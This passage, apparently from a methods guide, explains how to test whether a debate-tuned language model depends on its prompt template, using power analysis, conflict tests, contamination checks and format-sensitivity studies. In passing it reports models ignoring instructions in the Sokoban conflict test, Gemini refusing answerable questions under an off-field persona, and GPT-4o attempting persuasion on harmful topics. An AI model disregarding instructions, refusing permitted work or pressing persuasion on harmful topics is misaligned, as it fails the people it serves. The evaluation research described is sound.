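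Showing equivalence can take even more data. With a 3-point margin and 14% of questions discordant, the company would need about 1,300 questions for 80% power if the template made no difference. If the true effect were a 2-point loss, it would need about 8,600, because the test would have to distinguish a 2-point loss from a 3-point loss.

### Changes that happen without a new template

Some of the 70 discordant items in the 40/30 result would probably have changed even if the company had kept its old template. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, calls the rate of such changes the stochastic floor. He fed a model its own output for 30 steps, sometimes inserting extra text, and grouped the final texts into clusters by meaning. With the largest insertion in his main experiment, about 67% of runs ended in a different cluster from a matching run without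 it. But pairs of runs with no insertion also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time, so the insertion added only about 32 percentage points.

Those figures are about the meaning of texts, and the company needs a floor for right and wrong answers. It can get one by running its old template twice. Suppose 60 of the 500 answers change between right and wrong, a floor of 12%. If the new template is equally variable, then

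$$\underbrace{0.14}_{\text{two templates}} - \underbrace{0.12}_{\text{same template}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}})^2\big] = 0.02$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the chances that the model gets a particular question right with each template. Most of the discordant items come from ordinary randomness. The remaining 0.02 is still worth investigating, because it corresponds to a typical change of about 14 percentage points in a question's chance of a right answer. Some questions could be getting easier and others harder, with little effect on the total.

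#### Averaging several runs

The repeated runs recommended earlier reduce this randomness if the company averages the results for each question. With $K$ runs per template, the variance of the paired difference falls from 0.1396 to

$$0.0196 + \frac{0.12}{K}$$

With ten runs, the variance of the paired difference is 0.0316, and the number of questions needed to detect a 2-point change falls from about 2,700 to about 620. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more to the paired difference than the choice of questions does, so using more runs should often work well.

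More runs can only partly replace more questions. They measure the template's effect on these 500 questions more precisely, but another 500 might give a different result. Even with unlimited runs, the company's test could reliably detect only changes of about 1.8 points or more in questions of this kind. Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate of nine runs assumes a fixed set of tasks, so it leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks.

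Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging several runs. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes the randomness in each answer but triples the variance between questions. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and averaging more runs no longer reduces it.

#### How much variation to expect from agents

Agents can be much less consistent than their average scores suggest. In one of the software-repair experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

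A test with a single task needs especially many runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. Scores typically varied more between identical runs than average scores did between combinations. When two combinations were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. The company's scores are averages over hundreds of questions, so they should vary less between runs.

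#### Changes of answer without peer influence

In a debate, agents may also change their answers just because the program asks them again. Hao and colleagues separated these changes from those caused by other agents. Five GPT-4o agents first answered questions from MMLU-Pro alone. Where they disagreed, each agent answered again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. It saw no other answers, saw only the other agents' answers, or saw both their answers and their reasoning. The table sorts the 5,200 combinations of agent and question.

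| What the agent did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer even when it saw no others | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted another agent's after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but adopted another agent's after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

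When agents saw only the other agents' answers, they changed their own 2,436 times, but in 1,342 of those cases the agent had also changed its answer when working alone. Counting every change as peer influence would therefore greatly overstate that influence.

The second row may still include some chance changes, because each agent reconsidered alone only once, and one that kept its answer might have changed it on another try. The 37% figure applies only to questions on which the agents disagreed, where they were probably less certain. It ranges from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

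Small differences in wording affect how often agents change their answers. In a separate test on 198 GPQA questions, each agent saw only its own previous answer. Agents changed 8.8% of answers when told to answer "again" and 16.7% when told to "reconsider". Even among three identical first-round calls at temperature zero, 22.4% of pairs gave different answers.

If the company's new template changes how often agents switch answers, the company should therefore also run each template with agents seeing only their own answer. Subtracting the switches in those runs from the original count gives a fairer estimate of how the template affects peer influence, by the same logic as the difference in differences for accuracy.

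### Treating templates as a sample

Suppose the company tests five altered templates and finds losses of 0, 1, 2, 2 and 15 points. If it had tested only the first, it would have reported no loss.

The company should report each loss with an interval, along with the average (4 points), the standard deviation (6.2 points) and the worst case. If each loss has a standard error of about 1.7 points, as in the 40/30 result, chance could explain the differences among the first four losses but not the 15-point loss.

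All five losses are measured against the old template, so a lucky run of it would make every loss look larger. This is another reason to average several runs of the old template.

Zeng and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation in their work on improving agents. They ran each method several times, which produced different prompts or other material, and then tested each product repeatedly. The variance of a single score is

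$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise in testing one product and $\tau$ is the true variation between products. In their experiments $\sigma$ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and $\tau$ from 0 to 12.3.

The same split works for templates. The estimated $\tau$ for the company's five templates is $\sqrt{6.2^2 - 1.7^2}$, or about 6 points. A claim about templates in general has to allow for this variation as well as $\sigma$, which is all that matters for a claim about one template.

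Five templates support only a vague claim of the second kind. A standard 95% interval for the average effect runs from a loss of 11.7 points to a gain of 3.7. The interval is itself rough, because it assumes a normal distribution and one of the five losses is extreme.

#### Checking the worst case

The worst of several results is likely to look worse than it is, because bad luck helps to make it the worst. Zeng and colleagues show how large the opposite effect can be when the best result is chosen. They generated 100 sets of instructions for an agent and estimated how well it would do with the best set for each task. The estimated success rate rose from 49.2% with one random set to 61.8% with the best of 100. The same procedure would have reached about 58% even if all 100 sets had been equally good.

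The company should therefore test its worst template again, preferably on new questions. If the loss is still near 15 points, the problem is real.

It should also correct its p-values for the number of templates. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the 12/2 result were the most significant of five, its p-value would rise from 0.013 to 0.065, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

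Finding no bad template among five isn't very reassuring either. If one template in ten causes a serious failure, a random sample of five will include none of the bad ones 59% of the time. The company would need to test 29 templates to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

#### Analysing questions and templates together

Testing five altered templates on 500 questions gives 2,500 paired comparisons, but these are not independent, because the agent may get the same difficult question wrong with several templates.

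Miller recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, and the company can treat all the results for one question as a cluster. If every question appears with every template, the company can do this by averaging each question's change across the templates and calculating the standard error from the 500 averages. The clustered standard error can be much larger than the ordinary one. On MGSM, a benchmark with the same mathematics questions in many languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

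Clustering by question still treats the five templates as the only ones of interest. To generalise to others, the company can use a model with separate terms for questions and templates:

$$d_{qt} = \mu + u_q + v_t + e_{qt}$$

Here $d_{qt}$ is the change on question $q$ with template $t$, $\mu$ is the average change, $u_q$ and $v_t$ are the effects of the particular question and template, and $e_{qt}$ is the remaining variation. With $Q$ questions and $T$ templates, the variance of the estimated average is

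$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{Q} + \frac{\tau^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{QT}$$

The middle term doesn't shrink as the number of questions grows. If $\tau$ is 6 points, the standard error with five templates is at least 2.7 points, however many questions the company adds. Using twenty templates would lower that minimum to 1.3 points. If the company runs 10,000 debates under altered templates, it would learn more about unfamiliar templates from 20 templates and 500 questions than from 5 templates and 2,000 questions.

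The calculation assumes that the templates are a random sample. To get one, the company could list the headings, delimiters and section orders it considers reasonable, then have a program combine them at random. The results would apply to templates built from that list, but might not apply to a very different layout that a customer might write.

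## Why accuracy can hold steady without abstraction

Suppose the company tests enough questions to show that new persona names change its model's accuracy by less than 1 point. Low statistical power no longer explains the result, and the model clearly doesn't depend on the exact strings "Agent 1", "Agent 2" and "Agent 3". But the company can't conclude that the model learned a procedure that carries over to new settings, because accuracy can hold steady for several other reasons, and each needs its own test.

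### The model ignores the changed text

The Sokoban experiments in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* show how completely a fine-tuned model can ignore part of its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model and a Llama model on 3,981 examples, each pairing a puzzle position with an expert's next move. Every prompt used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves.

The researchers then renamed the moves. In one version, they stated in the prompt that 1 meant up, 2 meant down, 3 meant left and 4 meant right, and the puzzle accepted only those numbers. Other versions used letters or a mixture of symbols. Both models' success rates fell to zero in all three versions.

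A score of zero could mean either that the models could no longer solve the puzzles or that they chose good moves but gave them the old names. The researchers distinguished between these possibilities with a conflict test, in which they prompted the model to answer with numbers but the puzzle accepted only the old words.

| Model and training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Symbols | Conflict test |
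|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one fixed prompt | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Llama, one fixed prompt | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, varied prompts | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |

A high score in the conflict test is a bad sign because it means the model solved the puzzles by disobeying the instruction. After training on one prompt, Qwen scored 93%. For the varied training, the researchers replaced the four move names with random words in each example and stated what each word meant. The models then had to read the instructions to get the training examples right, and their conflict scores fell to zero.

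The habit came from training on the fixed prompt. At first, the models mostly used the move names the prompt allowed, but they did so less and less as training continued.

Training on one prompt doesn't always have this effect. The same study used a card game called General Points, in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 throughout training, and the tests changed their value to 5 or 7. Llama's success rate fell from 0.71 to zero with either new value, and it scored 0.68 in the conflict test, much as in Sokoban. Qwen's success rate fell from 0.61 to 0.23 and 0.25, but it scored only 0.01 in the conflict test.

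Qwen lost more than half its accuracy on the card game without falling back on the old card values. The new values are not much harder in themselves, since Qwen scored about 0.70 with them after varied training. The experiment doesn't explain the drop and covers only two games and two models, but it shows that a tester can't infer from a fall in accuracy that a model ignored the prompt.

#### Why a debate would not reveal this

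The habit was visible in Sokoban because a model that answered "up" when the puzzle required "1" failed. A debater can ignore its new name and still answer the question, so the accuracy of a model with the same habit should not drop when persona names change. This is an inference, because the Sokoban experiments did not involve debates.

This reasoning calls into question a conclusion in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025). The researchers tuned small models to classify film reviews as positive or negative using one prompt. Accuracy stayed high with two other prompts, and they concluded that the models had internalised the meaning of the task. But all the prompts asked for the same judgement about the same reviews, so a model that relied almost entirely on the review could also have done well.

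Tests of tool-using agents can avoid this problem by requiring the agent to use the new names. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) replaced the names of actions with synonyms, such as "find" for "search". An agent that used an old name received an error message, so it could not succeed by relying on its memory of the old names.

### A conflict test for debates

In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) ran conflict tests that are easier to adapt to a debate. They told models to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They scored every response against the original answer, so a model that ignored the instruction looked accurate.

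A model can also miss the original answer because it can't solve the problem. The researchers therefore counted only the questions that the model got right under the usual instruction:

$$\text{Failure rate} = P(\text{original answer under the new instruction} \mid \text{right under the usual instruction})$$

The tests covered Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. On one set of reading questions, the smallest model's failure rate was 95.7% and the largest model's was 4.2%. But size didn't always help. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, the largest model solved 97% under the usual instruction but had a higher rate of ignoring the instruction to double than a model a third of its size.

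The researchers did not tune any of these models on a fixed template, so the company would also have to test its base model.

#### Making an agent read its own name

The company could add one rule to every agent's prompt: "If your name is Carol, give twice your answer. Otherwise, give your answer." It would then run each question twice with the same saved answers from the other agents, naming the agent Bob the first time and Carol the second. If the answer to the original problem is 42, the possible results are:

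| Agent's name | Follows the rule | Ignores the rule | Doubles whatever its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Carol | 84 | 42 | 84 |

The two prompts differ only in the agent's name, so an agent can get both answers right only by reading the name. The company should leave out problems whose answer is zero and vary which name triggers the rule.

The test should also score each agent's response rather than the majority vote. If Alice and Bob correctly answer 42, the majority answer is 42 whether or not Carol follows the rule.

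Suppose the tuned model solves 400 questions as Bob but, as Carol, still gives the original answer to 300 of them, a failure rate of 75%. If the base model's rate is 10%, training probably taught the model to ignore the rule or the name. If the base model's rate is also 75%, the model already had this habit before training.

#### Making an agent keep track of other speakers

A second version could test whether agents notice who said what. The question might ask for the cost of seven tickets without giving the price. In the prompt, Alice says a ticket costs £6, Bob says £5 and Carol says £4, but only Alice is described as having seen this year's price list. The right answer is therefore £42. Changing only the name in that description to Bob makes the right answer £35.

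If the company rotates the informed speaker evenly among the three positions, an agent that always trusts the same position will be right a third of the time. The company can test a debate-structure rule the same way, by stating in one prompt that the first speaker's price is final and in another that the last speaker's is.

Neutral codes such as KX and RV would be safer here than ordinary names, in case the model associates a familiar name with reliability. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) similarly replaces tool names like "forecast" with codes like "function_01" when training agents, so that the agent has to read what each tool does. It describes a familiar tool name as the most direct shortcut available to a trained agent.

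Passing these tests would show that the company's model can read names and rules when the answer depends on them, but not that it can find the flaw in another agent's argument.

### The new template resembles the old one

A model may also keep its accuracy because the new prompt is hardly new. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) proposes a score for how close a test prompt is to the prompts used in training:

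$$S(p_{\text{test}}) = \max_{p \,\in\, \text{training prompts}} \cos\big(\eta(p),\, \eta(p_{\text{test}})\big)$$

Here $\eta$ turns a prompt into a list of numbers, and the cosine measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. A score of 1 means at least one training prompt's list points in exactly the same direction as the test prompt's list.

The company could calculate this score for each altered template and plot accuracy against it. If all the scores are around 0.99, steady accuracy is little evidence of how the agent handles unfamiliar layouts. If accuracy holds steady even for templates that score 0.6, resemblance is a less convincing explanation for it. The score is only a rough guide to difficulty, since one of the Alfworld agents did far worse after a single preposition changed.

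An experiment on random numbers shows why the distance matters. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained models to produce numbers that follow a distribution described in the prompt, using the same template for every training prompt. The researchers then tested the models on three other templates. One began with an unrelated sentence about the weather, one added a question, and one restated the details in JSON, a structured data format.

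The tuned models did better than their base models with every template, so the researchers inferred that the models had learned more than the training wording. However, two of the three new prompts contained the full original prompt. Only the JSON version really departed from it, and the smallest Qwen models did worst with that version. One had an error of 1.10 with JSON, compared with 0.53 to 0.73 with the other prompts.

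### The model remembers the answers

If the model has seen the questions before, it can recall the answers under any persona name. One way to check for this is to give the model only the first part of each question and see whether it can reconstruct the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) did this with MATH-500, a widely used set of mathematics problems. When given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accurately reconstructed the rest for more than half the problems. When given only the first 40%, it did so for 39.2% of the problems.

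The Qwen2.5 models also gave many correct answers to the shortened problems. That is hard to explain without memorisation, because the missing text often contains information needed to solve the problem.

The company could cut each of its 500 questions in the same way, remove any that remain solvable, and give the rest to both its base and tuned models. If only the tuned model answers them correctly, the questions probably leaked into the debate training. If both do, the questions were probably in the base model's training data. A model can have memorized an answer even if it can't reproduce the question, so the company should also write new questions and compare accuracy on those.

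### The base model could already do the task

If the company's base model had already scored 79% with both templates, scoring 80% with both after training would not show that the training taught anything general. Testing the base model with both templates, as described earlier, would show whether this was the case.

A large gain from training makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training can bring out knowledge that a model already has. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning with spurious rewards, which did not depend on giving the right answer. The model's accuracy still rose sharply on MATH-500, but it hardly rose on LiveMathBench, which showed no sign of having leaked into the model's training data.

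The few gains on LiveMathBench were on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The rewards therefore can't have taught the model how to solve them, and the model was probably close to solving them already.

The company could test this explanation by training a copy of its base model on the same debates with the rewards shuffled. If the copy also reaches 80% and keeps that accuracy when the personas are renamed, the original model's steady score is not evidence that it learned to debate.

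### The debate does little work

Changing the debate does not lower accuracy if the debate was not improving it, and a vote on the agents' first answers is often as accurate as a full debate. One reason is that agents often agree from the start. When Hao and colleagues gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 questions, the agents disagreed on only 1,048 of them, or 21%.

At that rate, the company's agents would disagree on about 107 of the 500 questions. If a new layout turned a tenth of those debates from right to wrong, overall accuracy would fall by only about 2 points. The company should therefore report accuracy separately for questions on which the agents initially disagree.

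Agents' explanations are not reliable evidence of whether the debate contributes anything. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested which answer a model favoured before it wrote any reasoning. When agents changed their minds in a debate, the new answer was often identifiable right after they had read the other agents' messages. The reasoning they then wrote seemed to elaborate a decision they had already made.

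An agent could still have compared the arguments as it read them, without writing the comparison down. To test this, the company could show Bob the same rival answer once with a sound argument and once with an argument that contains an obvious arithmetic mistake. An agent that compares arguments should adopt the answer less often when the argument contains the mistake, while an agent that only counts answers should adopt it equally often in both cases.

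### Changes cancel out or stay out of sight

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for changes that overall accuracy misses. They put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. For each question $i$, they estimated $\Delta_i$, the change in the model's chance of answering correctly, from 20 responses without the added text and 20 with it. They then averaged the size of the changes, ignoring their direction:

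$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

They also subtracted the part due to random variation, which they estimated by comparing the model's ordinary responses with one another. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average loss on the worst-affected 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
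| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change because gains on some questions offset losses on others. On the questions with the largest losses, its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of about 20 points.

Much smaller edits can have this effect. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making harmless changes to text, reports a test that replaced some words in science questions with words people often confuse with them. Accuracy barely changed for any model, but each model changed around fifty answers.

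In a debate, the vote can hide changes in the agents' answers even when those changes all go in the same direction. Suppose all three of the company's agents get the same 300 questions right with the old template. With the new one, Carol gets 60 of those wrong, while Alice and Bob still get them right. Carol's accuracy has fallen by 12 points, but the vote is still right on all 300.

A majority vote over repeated runs can have the same effect. *ReverseMath* (2026) compares mathematics problems with reversed versions, and counts a problem as solved if most of the sampled responses are right. Average accuracy sometimes changed only slightly while the set of solved problems changed a good deal. But a problem still counts as solved if its success rate falls from ten responses in ten to six in ten, so comparing the sets of solved problems misses that drop. The company should therefore save every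 agent's answer from every run and calculate the changes before taking any vote.

Very high or very low scores leave little room for change. GPT-4.1 had an instability of 1.0 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, but it answered just 3.8% of them correctly. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating such a result as evidence of robustness. If the company's model scored 99%, its accuracy could hardly rise with a new template, and any effect on its behaviour might show up only on harder questions.

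### Steady scores without template training

Scores also stay steady in experiments where nobody trained the model on a particular template. These experiments show that changing the prompt often makes little difference to the main result, whatever the model has learned.

#### Expert personas

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling a model it is an expert improves its answers. They gave six models 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 MMLU-Pro questions, with 25 attempts at each question under each prompt.

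No expert persona reliably raised accuracy on the science questions. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gained up to about 9 points.

The personas still affected the models' answers. Descriptions of a layperson, a young child or a toddler often lowered accuracy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received a persona from the wrong field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 out of 25 attempts, usually with the explanation that it lacked the expertise.

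The experiment supports the narrow claim that expert personas did not reliably help these models with questions of this kind. It also shows that a model can follow a description without becoming more accurate. The company should therefore include some personas that ought to change the answers, because a steady score with only flattering descriptions can't show whether the model uses them.

#### Memory of other agents

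In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) studied groups of six agents that each received one passage of text. Two passages contained evidence needed to answer the question, and four were distractions. Each agent first answered alone, then went through three rounds of choosing another agent's answer to read and revising its own.

Some groups began with a record of which agents had been useful on 40 earlier questions. The record made agents consult others who held the evidence more often, by 4.88 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.09 points with Gemma-4-31B. The quality of the final answers, measured by how closely their words matched the correct answers, showed no clear change:

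| Model | Change in answer score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −1.26 points | −3.15 to +0.62 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.23 points | −0.57 to +1.04 |

Chu and colleagues describe the effect on the answers as uncertain, which is more accurate than saying there was none. The Qwen interval includes a loss of 3 points. The Gemma interval is narrower, but Gemma scored only about 15 points out of 100 in both conditions, so it had little accuracy to lose.

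A small effect on accuracy would be unsurprising. With the record, the share of Qwen's consultations that offered a better answer than the agent's own rose from 18.7% to 20.9%. Agents adopted the other agent's answer in about a quarter of disagreements. If they adopted better answers at that rate too, the record would have improved the answer in about 0.6% of consultations. The experiment therefore supports the claim that memory changed whom the agents consulted, but it doesn't establish whether memory changed how well they answered.

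#### Personas for persuaders

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured how often models try to persuade a simulated user to believe a statement. They replaced the first sentence of the prompt with a role, such as online debater, peer supporter or political strategist. The behavior of GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was "relatively stable" across the roles, and the researchers concluded that their benchmark was reliable.

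But the rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the instruction to persuade the user "as if your life depends on it". A model could follow that instruction and ignore the role. On most types of topics, GPT-4o attempted persuasion nearly 100% of the time, so no role could have raised the rate much.

The results for the most harmful topics are more informative about GPT-4o, because it attempted persuasion in about 64% of those conversations and that rate could have risen or fallen. Its pattern was again similar across roles, though it made somewhat more attempts in a role that involved guiding users through controversial topics. Llama refused nearly all the harmful requests, so its rate could not have fallen much.

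The results support Kowal and colleagues' claim that the benchmark doesn't depend heavily on its opening sentence, but can't show whether the models took the roles into account.

### When steady scores do support abstraction

A defender of the company could object that a good reasoner should ignore a debater's name, just as someone who understands arithmetic gives the same answer when a colleague changes their name. On this view, a steady score is what we should expect from abstraction, and the company has no reason to apologise for it.

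A model that reasons abstractly should stay equally accurate when names that don't matter are changed, but so can a model that skips part of the prompt. A conflict test is needed to distinguish them.

The case for abstraction is stronger if the model passes several strong and varied tests. A model that ignores names should fail when the answer depends on one. Recalled answers don't help with new questions, and resemblance to the training template can't explain success with a very different layout. If the model also recovers from wrong majorities more often than its base model does, the debate must be helping. Abstraction would explain all of these results, while someone who doubted it would need a different explanation for each.

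Some tuned models come close to this standard. The prompts for the random-number models varied only modestly in wording, but the models could not have succeeded by ignoring the prompt, because the right numbers depended on the distribution it described. For all 12 models, the tuned version's worst result across the four prompts was better than the base model's best.

The Sokoban models provide stronger evidence because they were also given harder puzzles. The table compares two versions of Qwen trained with varied names for the moves. One learned only from the correct moves, and the other also learned from written reasoning.

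| Test | Moves only | Moves and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed moves (three versions) | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Conflict test | 0 | 0 |
| Larger grid | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Two boxes | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Larger grid and two boxes | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Both versions read the instructions, but the one trained with reasoning did far better on puzzles unlike those in its training. If the test had only renamed the moves, the two would have looked fairly similar. It is reasonable to credit the version trained with reasoning with some abstraction, although it still failed most of the hardest puzzles.

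A good result on the worst of several unfamiliar templates is further evidence. Varied training makes such a result more likely. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), training on more templates generally raised both average and worst-template performance, though each additional template helped less.

#### A probability example

Suppose the company considers four explanations for its model's 80% accuracy equally likely. The model may depend on the exact strings of its template, ignore persona names, have memorized the answers, or use a procedure that carries over. Assume that if an explanation is true, any result it predicts has a 90% chance of occurring and any result it doesn't predict has a 5% chance.

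The company first finds that accuracy is steady under new names. It then finds that the model can read its own name in the doubling test, and finally that it does equally well on new questions. If the results are independent under each explanation, Bayes' rule gives these probabilities, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Explanation | At the start | Steady under new names | Passes the doubling test | Solves new questions |
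|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on exact strings | 25% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Ignores names | 25% | 33% | 3% | 5% |
| Remembers answers | 25% | 33% | 49% | 5% |
| Uses a general procedure | 25% | 33% | 49% | 90% |

The steady score is strong evidence against dependence on exact strings. It does not help distinguish whether the agent follows a general procedure, ignores the names or remembers answers, because the score was equally likely under all three explanations. The probability of a general procedure rises from 25% to 33% only because dependence on exact strings is now much less likely.

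Only the new questions can separate memory from a general procedure. In the doubling test, a model that has memorized 42 can still read its name and answer 84. If the company had instead repeated the first test with ten more sets of ordinary names, the last three explanations would still be tied at about 33% each.

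## Why accuracy can fall without template memorisation

If the company's tuned model drops from 80% to 78% accuracy under a new template, we can't conclude that 2% of its skill depends on the old one. A drop does not measure how much a model memorised, as two hypothetical models show.

The first model has not memorised its template. It solves the questions as well as before, but the new layout leads it to phrase ten correct answers in a form the scoring program can't read. The second relies on its training template for 150 of the 400 questions it gets right. When the template changes, it has to solve those 150 as its base model would, and it still gets 140 right. Both models lose 10 questions out of 500, or 2 points, although only the second depended on its template, for more than a third of its correct answers.

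The size of a drop also depends on what the tester changed, as in the Alfworld experiments, and a drop of any size has several possible causes besides memorisation:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The parser misses correct answers | Score the replies by hand under both templates |
| The new prompt is ambiguous | Ask people what each agent has to do |
| The new prompt is longer | Add neutral text to the old prompt until the lengths match |
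| A rare name splits into more tokens | Compare names with the same number of tokens |
| The agents have less information or write fewer responses | Match both, as described earlier |
| The model is sensitive to format in general | Test the base model with the same layouts |

### Correct answers that the parser misses

Suppose the company's old template ends with an instruction to write "Final answer:" before the result, and the new one puts it at the top. Some agents no longer follow it when they reach the end of their reply. In one debate where the right answer is 42, Alice writes "Final answer: 42", Bob writes "so the total is 42" and Carol writes "Final answer: 45". The parser misses Bob's answer, so it counts one vote for 42 and one for 45. The tie-break happens to choose 45, even though two of the three agents answered 42.

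The company asks someone to read the last replies in every debate that the parser marked wrong, without telling the reader which template produced them.

| | Old template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Right according to the parser | 400 | 390 |
| Wrong according to the parser, but right on reading | 1 | 9 |
| Right after rescoring | 401 | 399 |

The drop shrinks from ten questions to two, or from 2.0 points to 0.4. A sample of the debates that the parser marked right also needs checking, because a parser can accept a number that the agent later rejected.

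Rescoring has to cover the base model too. Training may have changed how consistently the tuned model phrases its answers, so the parser could miss different shares of the two models' answers. That would distort the difference in differences even if both models solved the questions equally well.

Replies that the scorer misses can be evidence of memorisation. If the new template asks for the answer in square brackets and the tuned model keeps writing "Final answer: 42", it is following the old template's format. This affects how the model reports answers rather than how it finds them, so the company should publish both the strict score and the score after rescoring.

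### Ambiguity, length and unusual names

A new layout might show an agent the line "Previous answer: 42" without saying whose answer it was. The company could show a few such prompts to people who have not seen the old template and ask them what the agent should do. If they disagree, the prompt needs rewriting before the company uses it in a test.

Prompt length can affect accuracy even when the extra text is harmless, as it did for Mistral Large 3 in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A longer prompt can also leave less room for the reply, so the company should count how many replies stop at the token limit.

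A related problem is that a common name such as Alice may be a single token, while a rare one such as Thaddeus may split into several pieces that the model has seldom seen together. The nearest evidence on odd splits comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered questions from widely used benchmarks without changing the right answer. The table gives the loss in points from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

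| Model | Typos and odd spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and split words produce unusual tokens, but they also make a question harder to read, so these losses don't isolate the effect of unusual tokens. A rare persona name would probably cause a smaller loss, since it appears in only a few places and leaves the question intact.

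The second column is more worrying for the company. The extra characters, such as spaces, quotation marks and line breaks, are ones a tester might change around an agent's answer. The small Llama model, which had no debate training, lost over 20 points from the worst of them.

### General sensitivity to format

By 2023, researchers had already measured large effects of this kind in general-purpose models. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a grammar that builds prompt formats out of small parts. These include the separator after a field name such as "Passage", the spacing between fields, the capitalisation, and the style of numbering for answer options. Changing any part gives a new format with the same meaning. The researchers then measured the spread, which for formats $p_1, \dots, p_n$ is

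$$\text{Spread} = \max_i \text{Acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{Acc}(p_i)$$

Testing hundreds of formats on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread tests one promising format at a time on a small batch of questions. After each batch, it updates its estimate of that format's accuracy and chooses which format to test next. It uses half of its evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst.

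They applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five worked examples in each prompt. With only ten formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. The largest spread they report for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the sensitivity to format.

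These figures are not directly comparable with the company's drop. A spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it can widen but not shrink as the tester adds formats, while the company compares one old template with one new one. The figures still show that a model can lose many points when the prompt format changes, even if no tester has tuned it on one particular template.

The company also could not look up a list of hard formats, because the formats that are hard for one model are often not hard for another. When one format did worse than another on one model, it also did worse on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. This is another reason to compare the tuned model with its own base model.

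#### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Sclar and colleagues scored most answers by checking which of the valid options the model considered most probable. When they used exact prefix matching, which requires the model's output to begin with the expected answer, the median spread rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Changing a single detail of the format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases, compared with 11% under the first method. Part of the reason is that models often wrote something that was not a valid option.

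The scoring method could reverse which version of a prompt scored higher. In the paper's examples, removing the colons from one prompt raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when the researchers ranked the options. With prefix matching, the version with colons did better, with 61% accuracy against 33%.

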